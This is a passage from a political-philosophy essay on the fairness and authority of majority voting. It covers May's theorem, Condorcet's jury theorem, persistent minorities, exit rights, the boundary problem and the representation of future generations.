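- Positive responsiveness: if the group is tied or favours x, and one person moves towards x, the group then favours x.

Only majority decision meets all four. The proof is short:

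1. By equality, only the number of votes on each side matters.
2. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers. Reversing everyone's preference leaves the numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality it must also be reversed. Only a tie satisfies both.
3. Suppose x has more supporters than y. Imagine that just enough of them become indifferent to make the sides equal, which gives a tie. Now move them back to x one at a time. By positive responsiveness, x wins after the first move and keeps winning.

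Other methods fail at least one condition. Requiring a two-thirds vote for change favours the status quo, so it isn't neutral. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which violates equality. A coin toss can give different results from the same votes, so it isn't decisive in May's sense.

The conditions are attractive, but they don't suit every decision. For example, a criminal court that requires a unanimous jury deliberately favours the defendant. The theorem also doesn't extend to the district's choice among three buildings, because majorities can form a cycle when there are more than two options.

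### Better decisions than a coin toss

Estlund models democratic authority on the jury. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner he thinks is innocent, and a neighbour may not punish an acquitted man she thinks is guilty. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, but it would not if courts convicted people at random. Estlund argues that democratic laws similarly bind people because the democratic procedure tends to do better than chance, and does best among the procedures that all reasonable points of view could accept. Rule by experts might do better, but people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

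Condorcet gave a reason to expect majorities to be right. If three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they vote independently, their majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 10,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, the figure is about 98%. However, real voters copy one another and share biases, so their votes aren't independent. And if each voter is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35% of the time. Waldron adds, in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, that this argument can't persuade the losing side, who most need persuading, because people who have lost a bitter dispute about abortion, for example, don't believe that the winners were probably right.

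The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her argument on a group's diversity as well as its size. She uses a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which a random group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points. Critics, including the mathematician Abigail Thompson, deny that the theorem shows much about real groups. The theorem also assumes that all the problem-solvers have the same goal. A resident who cares most about health and one who cares most about learning would not agree on which solution was best, even if they found them all.

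The main weakness of any argument from good results is that people who disagree about values may also disagree about which results are good. Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and nearly everyone counts avoiding famine as success. But residents who disagree about the clinic and the school will also disagree about whether the council's past choices were better than chance. And if the two buildings are on a par, the vote had no right answer.

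### Consent that nobody gave

John Locke thought that people who agree to form a society thereby agree to majority rule. Few people have ever made such an agreement, and staying where they were born is hard to count as one. In 1748, David Hume compared treating residence as consent to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's orders by not jumping into the sea.

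Estlund replaces actual consent with "normative consent". He thinks an authority binds someone as though they had accepted it if refusing it would have been wrong. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger can't escape her authority by wrongly refusing it.

The passenger already has a duty to help injured people, so the imagined consent doesn't seem to add anything. In a thesis on political obligation, Hall argues that normative consent can't establish authority, and that even if it could, it would bind people to the procedures best at finding the truth, not to democratic ones. Estlund can answer the second point because he limits the choice to procedures that every reasonable view could accept. But he still has to show that a resident who would rather toss a coin is wrong to refuse a vote.

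Fairness therefore seems a better basis for authority than consent or good results when residents disagree about how to live. But a series of votes can be unfair as a whole even if each vote is fair.

### When the same people always lose

Suppose that 60% of residents speak one language and 40% another, and that they vote as two opposing blocs on ten decisions about schools, street signs and festivals. The larger bloc wins all ten. Each vote meets May's conditions, because those conditions apply to each decision separately, regardless of who won the others.

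Waldron doesn't think that losing repeatedly is a wrong in itself. Bolsheviks in the United States lost every vote, but outvoting them wasn't mistreatment. Christiano disagrees, because people need to be able to correct for others' biases and to live in a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never wins can do neither. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majoritarians also overlook the power of numbers. Each member of the larger bloc has one vote, like everyone else, but can rely on enough others voting the same way to win. The reason a group loses also matters, since Bolsheviks could in principle have won by changing people's minds, while a linguistic minority can't change the majority's first language by argument.

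One remedy is to share out the decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules under which a group controls roughly the same share of decisions as its share of voters. One simple rule divides the weight of each person's vote by one more than the number of decisions they have already won. If 60% of residents always disagree with the other 40%, the majority wins the first vote by 60 to 40. Its votes then count for half, so it loses the second by 30 to 40. The minority's votes are then halved too, and the majority wins the third by 30 to 20. After ten votes, the majority has won six and the minority four, however the council breaks ties. But the average resident now wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% under majority rule.

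If ten unanimous decisions came first, this rule would let the majority win the next six disputes in a row, because both blocs would already have many wins. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) discusses a condition that rules this out, and finds that few of the proposed rules are proportional even in very simple cases. Absent voters are another problem. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes AI delegates that vote in their place. None of these methods measures how much a decision matters, so a majority that sets the agenda could keep control of the schools and let the minority win on minor matters such as flower beds.

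The council could also exempt some matters from a vote. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* derives these limits from equality, the same principle that gives democracy its authority. An assembly that takes away some people's vote, freedom of conscience or basic income is no longer treating them as equals, so it can't appeal to equality when it demands their obedience.

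Waldron objects to letting courts decide what rights mean, because judges disagree about rights as much as legislators do and also settle their disagreements by vote, but are unelected. He makes a partial exception for minorities that face deep hostility and share too few interests with others to form coalitions. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that courts needn't be better than legislatures at identifying rights for judicial review to be justified. If each would miss a fifth of all violations, and they erred independently, both would miss only one violation in twenty-five. But two vetoes also block more harmless laws, and Fallon's argument is weakest where protecting one person's right means denying another's, as both sides say of abortion. Rights also do little for the 40% on the ten decisions, since a right to speak their language at home won't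 get them a school that teaches in it.

In a compromise, each side accepts something it considers second best, such as a school that teaches in both languages. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson think people owe one another some willingness to compromise out of mutual respect, while Simon May (not the May of May's theorem) thinks the only reasons to compromise are practical. If he is right, a secure majority may have no reason to offer anything. Compromise is then more likely if the rules give the minority something to bargain with, such as a veto over language policy.

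The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distrusts the search for consensus because she thinks every consensus excludes somebody, and calling it reasonable hides the exclusion. In her view, a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over what liberty and equality mean but accept each other's right to keep fighting. Her argument is a good reason not to treat any settlement as final. But adversaries have to share a commitment to the contest and its rules, and people who have lost every time have little reason to feel that commitment.

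### Leaving instead of voting

If the two blocs live in different places, they may not need a common decision. Suppose a district of 100 residents is split in half. In the north, 45 people belong to the larger bloc and 5 to the smaller, while in the south the numbers are 15 and 35. If each half votes separately, 80 people get what they want instead of 60. If both halves had the same mixture as the whole district, splitting it would not give more people what they want unless some of them moved.

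Nozick took this idea furthest in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for everyone, and proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members had chosen it and could leave. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), also gives people the right to leave but doesn't require groups to respect any other liberal value. He accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but thinks this affects their decision and not their freedom to make it.

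The freedom to leave may not be enough to make a group's decisions binding on members who reject its values. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony for joining another church had no claim to a share of its property, although they had worked there for years. Hutterites own everything in common, so a member who leaves may have no savings, no home and few friends outside. Such a member is formally free to go, but the colony's leaders have little reason to fear that they will. A rule that leavers take some money with them would make leaving easier, though it would also make common ownership harder to sustain.

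Children haven't chosen their community. Nozick admitted that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives, even if their parents consider that knowledge corrupting. Susan Moller Okin argued that girls often have the least chance to leave, because a group that restricts women's lives may also give its daughters little education and marry them young. An outside authority that guarantees schooling and a minimum age of marriage enforces a standard on people who reject it. Without such an authority, the right to leave mainly protects adults who already have somewhere to go.

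Communities also can't divide everything by territory. Smoke and infections cross borders, and the same river can't be both dammed and undammed. If a town taxes the rich to help the poor, the rich may move next door, so a town's freedom to live under its own rules can depend on what its neighbours do.

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argues that people with rival ways of life who can't separate should look for a modus vivendi, terms on which they can coexist peacefully without agreeing on values. They might divide the school timetable between two languages only to avoid constant conflict. Rawls worried that such arrangements last only as long as the balance of power does. Gray rules out regimes that practise torture or genocide, so he needs some common standard too, although a much thinner one than most liberals want.

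### Who belongs to the deciding group?

When a decision affects people outside a district, no voting rule can settle who should vote on it. Suppose a district with 1,000 voters wants to burn its rubbish where the smoke would reach a village of 500 voters just outside its border. The district votes for the incinerator by 600 to 400. If the villagers could vote, and all opposed it, it would lose by 900 to 600. Holding a vote on whether to include them doesn't help. The district alone would keep them out by 600 to 400, and the two places together would let them in by 900 to 600. Each electorate would vote to keep its own membership, and a vote to choose between the two would first require deciding who could take part.

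Many theorists have therefore looked for a principle that doesn't depend on a vote. One is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defends it in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, but notes that it can also be circular. If burning the rubbish affects one village and burying it affects another, then who is affected depends on the decision, which depends on who makes it. To escape the circle, he includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in principle means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

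Critics take this as a reason to reject the principle. Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing a husband from four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who buys a chocolate bar could have sent the money to a poor person in South Asia, so the principle seems to give that person a say in the purchase. It is also unclear why, if people get votes because of their interests, a villager who would breathe the smoke every day should get no more votes than a district resident who lives miles away.

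Another proposal gives a say to everyone whom a decision subjects to coercion or legal duties. This avoids a worldwide electorate, but it leaves out the villagers, who would breathe the smoke but aren't bound by the district's laws. People can have a say without a vote, however. When American pollution caused acid rain in Canada, the two governments could negotiate even though Canadians didn't vote in American elections.

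Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both principles unsatisfactory. He argues that we have to settle three things together: where and to whom a decision applies, who may take part, and which issues the group may decide. For example, the district and the village could set up a joint board for waste without giving the villagers a vote on the district's schools. This looks more promising than a single test of membership. It still requires a judgement about which interests are serious enough to justify a joint board, and people who value clean air and cheap waste disposal differently won't all agree on that.

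### People who cannot be asked

Future residents will also have to live with the incinerator, but neither they nor anyone they have chosen can negotiate over it. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions proxies as a way to represent them. But giving proxies votes in proportion to the number of people they represent would badly disadvantage the living. If 9,000 more people will live in the district over the next two centuries, its 1,000 present voters would become a lasting minority of 10%. The number of future people and their values also depend partly on what the district decides now.

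In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö suggests that for decisions affecting future people, counting interests must be replaced by an epistemic model, which treats voting as a way to find the right answer. Present voters would ask what would be good for future people instead of trying to add up future people's votes. That avoids inventing preferences for people who don't exist, but voters would still face the disagreement about what is good for anyone.

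Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents in 2015 to imagine that they were living in 2060 and to speak for the people alive then. Both methods can draw attention to harms that voters would otherwise ignore. But neither shows what people in 2060 will want, and a proxy for future people who had a veto could easily impose her own conception of the good in their name. This is a reason to let proxies ask questions and demand answers, but not make the final decision.

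It also matters whether later people can undo a decision. Waldron cites Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that Americans have an interest in obeying the law because people who are outvoted now may later be in the majority. Future people can't oppose a decision when the council makes it, so their only chance to object is to reverse it later.

Suppose the council could drain a wetland to build houses. There is a 60% chance that the next generation will prefer the houses and a 40% chance that it will prefer the wetland. On some common scale, its preferred outcome is worth 10 to it and the other is worth 0. If the council drains the wetland now, the expected value for the next generation is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the council waits, the next generation can choose for itself and get 10, assuming it can still build the houses. Waiting is then better unless the delay makes present residents worse off by more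 than 4 on the same scale.

Waiting to drain the wetland may well do lasting harm, because families who need homes now can't get back the years they spend without them. Similarly, a patient who dies for want of a clinic gains nothing from the council keeping its options open. Reversibility is therefore a reason to wait only when the harm of waiting is small or temporary. It also doesn't justify a permanent ban on draining the wetland. Like draining it, a ban would try to make the choice for the next generation, though later residents could repeal the ban.
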